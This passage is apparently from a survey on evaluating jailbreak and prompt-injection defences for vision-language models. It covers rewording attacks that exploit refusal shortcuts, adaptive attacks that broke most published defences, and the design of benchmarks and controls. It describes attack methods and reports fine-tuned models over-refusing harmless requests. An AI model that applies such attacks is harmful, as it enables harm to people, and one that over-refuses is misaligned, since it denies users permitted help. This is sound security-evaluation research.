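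To test whether models had learned this shortcut, Chen and colleagues reworded VLGuard's unsafe requests so that each began with the word typical of harmless ones. Their main target was LLaVA-1.5 7B, fine-tuned on a mixture that included VLGuard. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.23% with the original wording. With one rewording per request, it rose to 29% according to the paper's text, or 25% according to one of its tables. When an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked, the ASR passed 50% with three rewordings per request and approached 90% with more.

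Two checks support the explanation. Paraphrases that didn't start with the chosen word remained ineffective, so the extra attempts alone can't account for the increase. When Chen and colleagues masked that word in the model's input, the probability of a refusal rose sharply.

The shortcut also makes the model refuse harmless requests. When harmless requests were reworded to begin with the word typical of unsafe ones, the fine-tuned model refused 92% of them on the first attempt, compared with 4.5% in the original wording. The table gives the main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, in percent. Mixed fine-tuning trains on safety examples and ordinary data together, and post-hoc fine-tuning adds the safety examples after ordinary training. NPO and RMU are the two remedies the paper proposes.

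| Training | ASR, original wording | ASR, up to three rewordings | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| NPO unlearning | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU unlearning | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

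Rewording also made the model without safety training (first row) comply more often. That model had never seen VLGuard, so the bias in VLGuard can't be the only reason the attack works. Fine-tuning still lowered the three-attempt rate from 90% to 55%, so it did protect the model, but far less than a rate of 0.2% suggests.

The results were similar for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. Rewording had a weaker effect on SPA-VL, a separate collection of harmful requests, where it raised the ASR of the fine-tuned 7B model from 14% to 38%. Without rewording, that model refused 69% of the SPA-VL requests used to test over-refusal, compared with 15% for the original model. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that VLGuard's simple refusals made models much more cautious in general.

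Although the model and the training data are multimodal, the shortcut is entirely in the text, and the attack does not change the image. A multimodal defence can therefore fail for a reason unrelated to vision.

#### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues blame the refusals in the training data, because they give the model something to associate with an opening word. Their remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a model instead of teaching it a new response. One of the two methods, RMU, minimises

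$$\ell_u(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\big[\|M_\theta(x)-c\,v\|^2\big],$$

where $D_u$ is the set of unsafe examples, $M_\theta(x)$ the model's internal representation of an example at a middle layer, $v$ a fixed random vector and $c$ a constant that sets its length. Training pushes the representation of unsafe material towards something meaningless. The other method, NPO, treats the unsafe examples as negative ones and pushes the model's predictions away from those of the original model. Both add ordinary training on harmless examples, because unlearning on its own tended to make the models unstable or collapse.

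RMU held the three-attempt ASR to 10.2% and refusals of reworded harmless requests to 7.6%. Accuracy on VQAv2, the set of questions about photographs, fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. In the same paper, by contrast, filtering unsafe examples out of LLaVA's pre-training data had almost no effect on safety.

The unlearned model refused only 5% of the unsafe requests in their original wording and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. The irrelevant answers count as safe because the judge checks only whether an answer is related to the unsafe request. They do no harm, but a user whose legitimate request resembles an unsafe one would probably prefer a clear refusal.

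The evidence that unlearning resists new attacks is also weaker than it looks. The rewording attack exploits a bias that comes from training on refusals, and the unlearned models had no such training. Chen and colleagues also tried a more general attack. They optimised a string of 20 text tokens against the original LLaVA and added it to requests for all the models. It succeeded 2.3% of the time against the RMU model, but only 5.5% of the time against the model with mixed fine-tuning, which the rewording attack broke in more than half of cases. Since the string failed to expose a known weakness in one model, it could easily miss an unknown weakness in another. A convincing test would use an attack designed against the unlearned model itself. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the areas in which researchers have repeatedly broken published methods.

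### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, is the broadest test of this problem. Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, observes how the defended system responds and uses the results to choose better inputs. They did this in four ways. One used gradients, another trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a third was an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. They checked every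 successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just fooled the scoring program.

Static scores were misleading for two of the defences. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attack success rates against the two defences were as low as 1% for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The evolutionary search raised the rate above 95% for both. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third defence, RPO, adds protective text that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Two attack methods succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time.

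Nasr and colleagues noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these three defences. The protective text had stopped particular inputs rather than whole kinds of attack.

All of these tests used text, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often an attack on a multimodal defence would work. The method carries over more easily, because people and language models can revise words inside a picture or on a web page as easily as words in a prompt. Several multimodal defences also closely resemble the ones that failed. One is AdaShield's protective instruction, which did well in MMJ-Bench and OmniSafeBench-MM, but only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

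An attacker with access to the model's weights can also run gradient searches on the pixels. The resulting images rarely transfer to other models, so someone attacking a closed model would have to use methods that need only its responses.

### A smaller gap in 2026

He et al. compared static and adaptive attacks directly in June 2026, again using text. They tested two small open models on AgentDojo tasks, with and without seven defences against prompt injection. For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

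The static and adaptive success rates are not fully comparable. The static rates come from 420 test cases. Because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, their rates come from only 40 cases, described in the paper as a vulnerable subset. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases, and running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much. With so few cases, a success rate of about 40% also has a standard error of nearly eight percentage points, and picking the highest of several noisy success rates tends to exaggerate the result. The increase is still much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, attacks and defences.

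Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against three of the defences that did best against static attacks. A developer who chose one of these defences from the static results might have expected far more protection than it gave.

#### When the training attacks are all alike

An obvious response is to train models on adaptive attacks as well. He et al. tried this with attacks from a language model that they rewarded for success. Once the attacking model found wordings that worked, it kept producing variations of them, so its attacks clustered around two templates. After training on these attacks, Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to one family of attacks left out of the training, with the attack success rate rising from 25.7% to 30.7%.

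The paper's results are less discouraging than its description of them as a failure to generalise. The average ASR over all unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the ASR under an evolutionary search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. However, the protection was uneven, and the training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

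RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, tries to use a feature that the attacker can't rewrite. After reading a web page or an email, the agent has to explain how its next action follows from the user's original task. An instruction to send money to a stranger doesn't follow from a request to compare hotel prices, however the attacker words it. Adding such reasoning to the earlier training reduced the ASR from 19.6% to 4.2% for unfamiliar static attacks, and from 40.0% to 27.5% for the evolutionary search. The full method also rewards the attacking model for finding new kinds of attack, and kept the ASR below 10% for each of six adaptive attacks.

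These results come from RETA's developers, so they need confirmation from attackers who want it to fail. The approach also relies on the agent checking its actions against a trustworthy user task, which is available in a prompt injection but not in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

On the image side, several recent defences alter the picture or its embedding when the model is used, and leave the weights unchanged. They are cheaper to set up than adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced one for CLIP, the model whose image encoder LLaVA uses. The defence adds a little random noise $n$ to an image $x$ and measures how far the embedding $f$ moves:

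$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

The embeddings of attacked images move unusually little, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. If $\tau$ is below a threshold, the defence briefly searches for a small pixel change that moves the embedding as far as possible. The idea is that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region, so almost any move out of it is an improvement.

Across 16 image classification datasets, this counterattack raised average accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2% at a budget of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 and 5.5 points respectively. However, Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew CLIP's weights but was unaware of the counterattack. False stability is a by-product of the usual attack, which pushes the image in the direction that most increases the model's error. An attacker who knows about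 the defence could look for a misleading image that isn't falsely stable. Xing and colleagues explain in their appendix how to do this by including an approximation of the counterattack in the attacker's search, but they report no results. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a later defence of the same kind, also assumed that the attacker was unaware of it.

Researchers promoting rival defences have since re-tested some of these methods. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that the counterattack gives limited robustness against a 100-step attack, whereas Xing and colleagues used ten steps. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests a different defence, which averages the model's predictions over transformed copies of the image. This defence had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared, but its accuracy under attack fell to single digits at 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255. These tests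 used stronger attacks, but none designed specifically against the defence being tested.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) did test adaptive attacks, and describes its own defence's robustness to them as nontrivial and better than that of other test-time defences, a more modest claim than it makes for the standard attack. No group without a competing defence seems to have published a similar test of the counterattack. Rivals have more reason to look for weaknesses in it than in their own methods.

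#### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

ATAC's results under the standard attack show how a defence can exploit a feature of the attack. The method compares an image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, which is typical of attacked images, it moves the embedding a long way along that direction. At 4/255, accuracy across 13 datasets averaged 80.9% on attacked images but only about 60% on clean ones, and it was higher on attacked images in every dataset. On Country211, a dataset for predicting where a photograph was taken, accuracy was 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones.

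True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. An attacker is always allowed to leave the image as it is, so $\delta=0$ belongs to the permitted set $S$ and

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\ \leq\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}.$$

Here $f$ is the whole defended classifier and $y$ the right answer. The attack must therefore have been helping the model. The standard attack uses the right answer to choose which way to push the image, so the direction of the push contains information about that answer, which ATAC can apparently recover. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in the standard attack, and report that it still outperformed other methods against attacks that limit or remove the flaw. But a real attacker would do better to submit the clean photographs than the attacked ones, so 80.9% can't be a measure of security.

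### A result that depends on one template

A test with a single template can also make a defence look worse than it is. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would read out personal information, such as passwords and phone numbers, from pictures. Its main set has 500 computer-generated images of sticky notes, each with a request claiming that the information belongs to the user. As a defence, the researchers then added an instruction telling the models not to disclose such information.

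The instruction reduced the leak rate from 38.2% to zero for GPT-5.2, from 20.4% to zero for Grok-4 and from 74.4% to 2.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 60.6% with and without the instruction. A developer with only these results would conclude that the instruction was useless for Gemini.

The instruction worked on other inputs. On 24 real screenshots, such as emails, forms and chat messages, it reduced Gemini's leaks from 50% to zero. On 48 items with the information in plain text, leaks fell from 89.6% to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure was specific to the sticky-note template.

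This is plausible, but the comparison is small. With no leaks in 24 screenshots, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The screenshots also differ from the sticky notes in several ways, so it's unclear which feature of the template mattered. A tie at exactly 60.6% on 500 images is a little suspicious, because a technical fault that kept the instruction from reaching the model would give the same result. Repeating the test with several kinds of synthetic image would help to rule out such a fault.

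The wording of the request also mattered. On a sample of 96 sticky notes, Claude 4 Sonnet leaked the information 86.5% of the time when the user claimed they couldn't read their own handwriting, and 38.5% of the time when the user cited compliance. Some of these leaks may not be failures, since a person who can't read their own note has a good reason to ask. VisualLeakBench reports no test of whether the protective instruction makes models refuse such legitimate requests.

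### Objections to adaptive testing

Developers of defences can object that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Real attackers have limited money and patience, and they may lose their accounts, as Goodfellow conceded.

This objection is fair for some results but not for *Safety Mirage*, whose attack needs only a few rewordings and no access to the weights. Chen and colleagues found the right opening word by studying the training data, but the word is so common that a user could use it by accident. A developer who relies on this objection should state what resources they assume the attacker has, and measure how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts, the computing time and the attacker's skill. They also need evidence that real attackers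 stay within those limits.

A related argument is that a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort, even when a determined attacker can still succeed. To support this, a developer has to measure the attacker's effort with and without the defence, using the best known attack in each case. The results for LLaVA give a rough example. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. With one rewording, the ASR is 74% for the original model and 25% after mixed fine-tuning, so the averages are about 1.3 and 4 attempts. The defence roughly triples the attacker's effort, but four attempts may take only a few minutes. Using the static rate of 0.23% would instead give an average of about 440 attempts.

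The independence assumption seems reasonable here. At 24.7% per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 57% of the time, and the measured rate was 55%.

Some defences increase the computation an attack needs by more. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, broke a text-only defence with a reported ASR of 0% in some settings, then built a replacement. Their best adaptive attack on the replacement succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Whether such an increase deters anyone depends on how much computation the attack needed originally and how often the attacker can reuse the result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one optimised image worked on requests that weren't part of the optimisation, so an attacker might do the extra computation once and then use the same image many times.

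Finally, companies usually combine several defences, while Nasr and colleagues tested each one in isolation. A combination may well be much stronger than any of its parts. With three layers, the chance that an attack gets through is

$$\Pr(F_1F_2F_3)=\Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\,\Pr(F_3\mid F_1F_2),$$

where $F_i$ means that layer $i$ fails to stop the attack. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, only 0.1% get through. If all three layers miss the same attacks, the figure is still 10%.

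Results from OmniSafeBench-MM suggest that overlap between defences can be a serious problem. JailGuard and CIDER succeeded and failed against the same attacks, so combining them would probably add little. QGuard did best where they were weak, so combining it with either of them is more promising. However, the attacks in these tests were static. An adaptive attacker would look for an input that gets past every defence at once, which would be easier if the defences relied on similar features.

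Layers can also interfere with each other. When Xing and colleagues added their counterattack to adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders, average accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9% with FARE but only from 26.5% to 29.1% with TeCoA. They explain that adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, and the counterattack relies on that sensitivity. The attacker in this test was again unaware of the counterattack. To show that a combination is secure, evaluators would have to let the attacker adapt to the complete system. They would then have to remove one layer at a time and repeat the attack to see how much each layer contributes.

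## Tests that are harder to overfit, and how to read a robustness claim

Developers overfit a test when their choices, such as training data or settings, suit its particular inputs better than the danger those inputs represent. Evaluators can make this harder by hiding some attacks from developers, letting an attacker adapt to the finished defence, or adding measurements that expose shortcuts. Most of these remedies have a drawback, often that the result is harder for outsiders to check or repeat.

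### Holding out attack families

Holding back a random tenth of a test set doesn't help much if the other nine tenths use the same templates. Evaluators can instead group attacks by how they work and keep a whole group out of development. With $k$ families, the developers build $k$ versions of the defence, each without one family:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{held-out}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f=1}^{k}\text{ASR}_f(d_{-f}).$$

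Here $d_{-f}$ is the version of the defence developed without family $f$, and $\text{ASR}_f$ is the attack success rate against it for that family. The report should also include the worst of the $k$ results, since an attacker will choose that family. The main drawback is having to train the defence $k$ times.

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) ran four published families of image attack on 313 harmful requests. Their results show how little the ASR for one family predicts the ASR for another. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for four of the models they tested.

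| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 |
| MML, one disguise | 81 | 2 | 90 | 96 |
| MML, another disguise | 83 | 0 | 41 | 95 |
| CS-DJ | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 |
| VisCo | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 |

An evaluator who tested Claude with every attack except CS-DJ would have found no rate above 3%, yet CS-DJ worked on almost a third of the requests. Rates can also differ within a family. In the two MML rows, Qwen complied more than twice as often with one disguise as with the other.

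The result also depends on how evaluators divide attacks into families. If two families both put typed text in a picture, holding one out proves little. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, introduced a method that starts from a taxonomy of text jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) use this taxonomy to sort attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assign each attack to a single mechanism. A similar scheme for images would make claims about held-out attacks easier to check.

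A held-out attack family works only once, because developers who see a poor result, revise the defence and test again have started to develop against that family. Held-out tests also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Private and renewed items

Secret items can't end up in training data. AILuminate, MLCommons' family of safety benchmarks, has more than 24,000 text prompts in each language it supports, split between a public practice set and a private official set. If the two sets are equally hard, a system that does much better on the practice set has probably learned the practice items. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts in the collection so far, but only 477 test images.

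#### The image track of 2025

In October 2025, MLCommons released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which included image inputs. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, started with 400 public items that pair 200 images with two short texts each. Image and text are harmless separately and dangerous together, such as a picture of bleach with a question about drinking it, so the design should limit visual leakage. They ran five models with public weights on the plain items, then applied two jailbreak tactics that they kept secret from the public. The benchmark's main result is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe responses:

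$$\text{RG}=S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{attack}}=83.25\%-57.98\%=25.27\ \text{points}.$$

This average combines very different results. One tactic always produced unsafe responses from one model and never from another. The other lowered every model's score, but only by 3 to 20 points. One of the five models was safer under attack than without it. Goel and colleagues present the image track as a trial of the method, which seems right given that it covers two tactics and five unnamed models.

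The text track had a drop of 19.81 points across 39 models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the drop for image models "even larger", but the two tracks used different items, attacks and models, so the comparison doesn't show that images make models more vulnerable.

The judge adds more uncertainty. It read a human-written description of each picture because earlier work had found that many models misunderstood the images. On plain items, it missed 5.5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones. If those rates also held under attack, correcting for them would widen the gap to about 30 points. But Goel and colleagues tested the text track's judge, the same model with different instructions, on attacked prompts. It missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If the image judge did equally badly under attack,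 the corrected gap would be only about 14 points. Outsiders can't repeat the test to find out because the tactics are secret.

#### What renewal does to comparisons

Version 1.0, from October 2026, covers only text, although MLCommons had planned broader support for other inputs. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with public weights on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 areas of harm, and counted results from 11 attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

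The gap in the text track of version 0.5 was more than twice as large, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions, so the difference doesn't show that models became much more resistant in a year. To measure progress, evaluators have to run some of the same models on both versions.

Suppose, for example, that last year's defence had an attack success rate of 4% on the old items and this year's has 6% on new ones. If last year's defence scores 12% on the new items, they are harder and the new defence is better. Without testing the old defence on the new items, the new defence would look worse. This test is easy to run when the old model's weights are still available, but a company may have withdrawn a closed model by then.

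#### Who can check a private test

When a test is private, readers have to trust the tester. Maple and colleagues publish each system's overall grade and resilience gap, but share the prompts, responses and human labels only with authorised auditors. So far, a member of the consortium has reviewed the attack implementations. That is better than relying on a developer's word, but a reviewer from outside the consortium would be more convincing.

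They also withhold each system's results for particular kinds of harm, because the judge still makes too many errors and the samples are small. With 24 requests per area, one response changes the no-attack score by about four points. Withholding the results seems sensible, but it means a buyer worried about one kind of harm can't look up how a system scored on it.

Keeping the prompts secret doesn't stop developers from training against the same kinds of attack, because the attacks in version 1.0 come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Testing a closed model also means sending the private prompts to its developer's servers, whereas evaluators can run a model with public weights on their own machines.

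### Adaptive tests with a stated budget

Memorising old inputs helps little in an adaptive test, but the result means little unless the report states the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may know everything inside the model, see only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or see only its final answers. A full statement of the budget would also include the number of queries, the computing time and the hours of skilled work.

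The number of queries an attack is allowed can greatly affect whether it succeeds. GCG, a gradient attack on text, normally makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of just 20 tokens. A test that stopped it after 1,000 queries would use less than half a percent of that total, so the attack's failure would be very weak evidence that a defence works.

Instead of one ASR, evaluators can report how success rises with spending:

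$$\text{ASR}(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{c_i\leq b\}.$$

Here $b$ is the budget and $c_i$ is what the attacker spent before the first success on goal $i$, with $c_i=\infty$ if no attempt succeeded. Two defences may have the same ASR at $10 per goal but very different ASRs at $1,000.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports robustness as the estimated dollar cost of reliably getting a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That cost was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 in Grok's weakest area. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

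The $24 result shows that an attacker needs to spend no more than about $24, because somebody has done it. An attacker might not need to spend $14,000 to match the other result, because a more skilled tester might find a cheaper method, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it for almost nothing.

This dependence on the testers' skill is the main weakness of adaptive testing. One way to check their skill is to give them the same budget to attack a defence with a known weakness. If they can't break it, their failure against the new defence is weak evidence of robustness. The budget also has to be large enough. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day shouldn't count as secure in the way good encryption is.

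### Contests with human attackers

In Nasr and colleagues' online contest, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack used for comparison succeeded in none. A person can try an idea, see why it failed and change approach.

A contest needs prizes or some other incentive, a system that many people can attack at once, and staff to verify the winning entries. Even then, the number of successful attacks doesn't show which defence is stronger. There were 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but Spotlighting may only have attracted more attempts. If organisers recorded how many people tried and for how long, they could compare defences more fairly by success per attempt or time until the first success.

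Contests are also hard to repeat. Another group of participants will have different skills, and the same group will have learned from the first round. A developer who fixes the reported weaknesses and holds a second contest can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the fixes and how much from a weaker or less interested group. Including the old version in the second contest, without telling participants which is which, would give a fair comparison.

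Successful entries can later be reused as a regression test, but they are then a static test like any other. Nasr and colleagues' contest used text. For a product that accepts images, organisers should let participants upload their own, because a contest with fixed images would leave out most of the attacks discussed above.

### Control runs without the image

Control runs need far fewer resources than contests, and anyone with the test items can repeat them. The evaluator keeps the harmful request the same and removes the image or replaces it with an unrelated one. On GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues found an ASR of 1.3% for the request alone, 0.0% with a harmless unrelated image and 28.4% with a CS-DJ image. A picture alone clearly wasn't enough to make the model comply. The paper's attacks also include neutral wrapper text, so some of the increase could be due to wording unless the control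 runs used the same wrapper.

Finding out which feature of the picture matters is harder. Chen and colleagues attribute a difference to one feature only if no other feature they measured changed with it. In one test, they swapped generated pictures between requests, so the pictures no longer matched the requests but the layout and amount of visual detail stayed the same. The attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B fell by about 12 points, while the other four models in the main comparison showed no significant change.

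They also found a fault in their earlier tests. The ASR had seemed to rise with the number of pictures in the image, but the harmful text was missing from some versions. When they kept the text visible and varied only the number of distracting regions, Gemma 3's ASR stayed at about 46%.

Two versions of the CS-DJ image that differed in padding and borders had ASRs of 60% and 41% on Gemma 3. A defence paper that recreates an attack with slightly different borders could therefore report a large improvement that the defence did not cause. To avoid this, the original and defended models need to receive exactly the same files.

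A low ASR after deleting the image is meaningless if the harmful request appeared only in the image, because the model has nothing left to refuse. In that case, the control run should enter the request as ordinary text. Small differences in ASR may also come from the judge. Chen and colleagues are cautious about differences of about ten points because judges disagree by roughly that much, and their own judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time.

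### Reporting harm, over-refusal and ability together

Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not. These models may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. They may also have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained, or the judge may have made different errors with and without the attack. The resilience gap can't distinguish these explanations, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores.

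The average gap also differed between smaller and larger models. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points. If the overall figure of 7.57 gives each model equal weight, the five larger ones averaged close to zero.

A useful extra test is to put harmless requests into the same wrappers and image formats as the attacks. A model that understands the requests will answer the harmless ones and refuse the harmful ones, while a model that reacts to the format will refuse both. This is harder than a test with ordinary harmless questions, which may look nothing like an attack.

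Evaluators need at least three results from the defended system: how often it complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones and how accurate it is on ordinary tasks. Other measures can help, and Xu and colleagues propose seven for attacks, three for defences and four for judges, partly because an attack with a high ASR may not work reliably when repeated. Combining everything into one score is risky because the weights determine how many unnecessary refusals are worth one prevented harm, and the right weights for a medical service would be very different from those for a children's game.

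The extra tests take time, and people have to decide which borderline requests are harmless. Developers can also overfit to these requests, for example by training a model to answer a familiar set of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The harmless requests therefore need the same protection against overfitting as the harmful ones, including some private or new items.

### Reading one claim from start to finish

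Suppose a paper claims that "our defence cuts ASR from 48% to 1% on a standard image jailbreak set". The claim and all the figures below are invented. The set has 500 requests, so the number of successful attacks fell from 240 to 5.

**What was the threat model?** If the attacker is an ordinary user who sends one image and one message and doesn't know about the defence, the result is relevant to people who copy known jailbreaks. It is not evidence about someone who studies each refusal and tries again, or who can inspect the model's weights. The test had no prompt injections, so a practitioner can't use it to judge whether the defence protects an agent from instructions planted on web pages. If the paper has no threat model, the result shows only that most of these 500 inputs stopped working.

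**Did the training data resemble the test?** Suppose the developers trained the defence on harmful requests typed into images, and the test set uses typed requests too. The defence could have achieved its 1% attack success rate (ASR) by recognising harm or by recognising the format. To find out which, the developers should train a version without typed requests and test that version on typed requests. If its ASR is 30%, a practitioner should expect much less protection against new formats than the original 1% would imply. If its ASR is 2%, that is good evidence that the defence works beyond the formats in its training data. The developers should also disclose how many versions they tried, because the best of several test scores is partly luck.

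**Does text alone give the same result?** Suppose the undefended model's ASR is still 45% when a blank picture replaces each image. The set then mostly tests text, so the result can't support a claim about visual safety, though the defence may be a good text filter. If the rate falls to 3%, most of the successful attacks depended on the images, and the result is evidence about image attacks. For items with the request only in the image, the comparison should use the same request in written form, for the reason given above.

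**How many attempts did the attacker have?** The 48% and the 1% must come from the same number. If the undefended model faced 20 independent attempts per request and the defended model only one, the comparison is badly misleading. A single-attempt rate of 3.2% is enough to produce 48% over 20 attempts:

$$1-(1-0.032)^{20}\approx48\%.$$

The real improvement would then be from about 3% to 1%. If both figures come from one attempt, the practitioner can conclude that the defence helps against a single try. If an attacker makes 20 attempts without learning from earlier ones, an ASR of 1% could stay at 1% or rise to 18%. If the 1% was measured over 20 attempts, the claim is considerably stronger.

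**How accurate was the judge?** Five flagged responses out of 500 could all be false alarms, so someone should read them. More seriously, the defence may have made harmful responses harder to spot, perhaps by adding warnings to them. Suppose people read a random 100 of the 495 responses that the judge passed and find four harmful ones. Then about 20 of the 495 are probably harmful, and the true ASR is nearer 5% than 1%. If they find none, the practitioner can be fairly confident that the true ASR is below about 4%. They would have to read many more to support the 1% figure.

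**What happened to harmless requests?** The developers should test harmless requests both in ordinary form and in the format of the attack. Suppose they get these refusal rates:

| Harmless requests | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form | 3% | 5% |
| Typed into an image | 4% | 60% |

The defence has mainly learned to treat typed text in images as a sign of harm. A company whose users rarely send such images might accept that, but a company that reads scanned letters couldn't use the defence. If the second row had gone from 4% to 6%, the practitioner could conclude that the defence distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in the same format.

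Even the small increase in the first row may matter. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks like those in the test. The defence would prevent about 470 harmful responses and cause about 20,000 extra refusals, or roughly 43 refusals for each harm prevented. That many refusals are clearly justified if the harm is a weapon recipe, but probably not if it is a rude joke. The company should also compare accuracy on ordinary tasks, because a defence can make answers worse without causing a refusal.

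**Who attacked the defence knowing how it worked?** If nobody did, the 1% applies only to the old attacks, and the practitioner should assume that a determined attacker will do better. If only the developers tried, their effort and budget matter, since they had little reason to want the defence to fail. Suppose an independent team spends a week on it and reaches an ASR of 35%. The 1% is then no longer a useful measure of security, but the defence may still help. If the same team reaches 90% against the undefended model with the same budget, the defence gives substantial protection. If it reaches 38%, the defence adds very little.

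The best evidence for a robustness claim would be that several skilled teams knew the defence's design and failed to break it, despite having a generous stated budget with which they broke a comparable defence. That would justify relying on the defence against attackers with similar resources, as long as the model, the defence and the known attack methods stay roughly the same.
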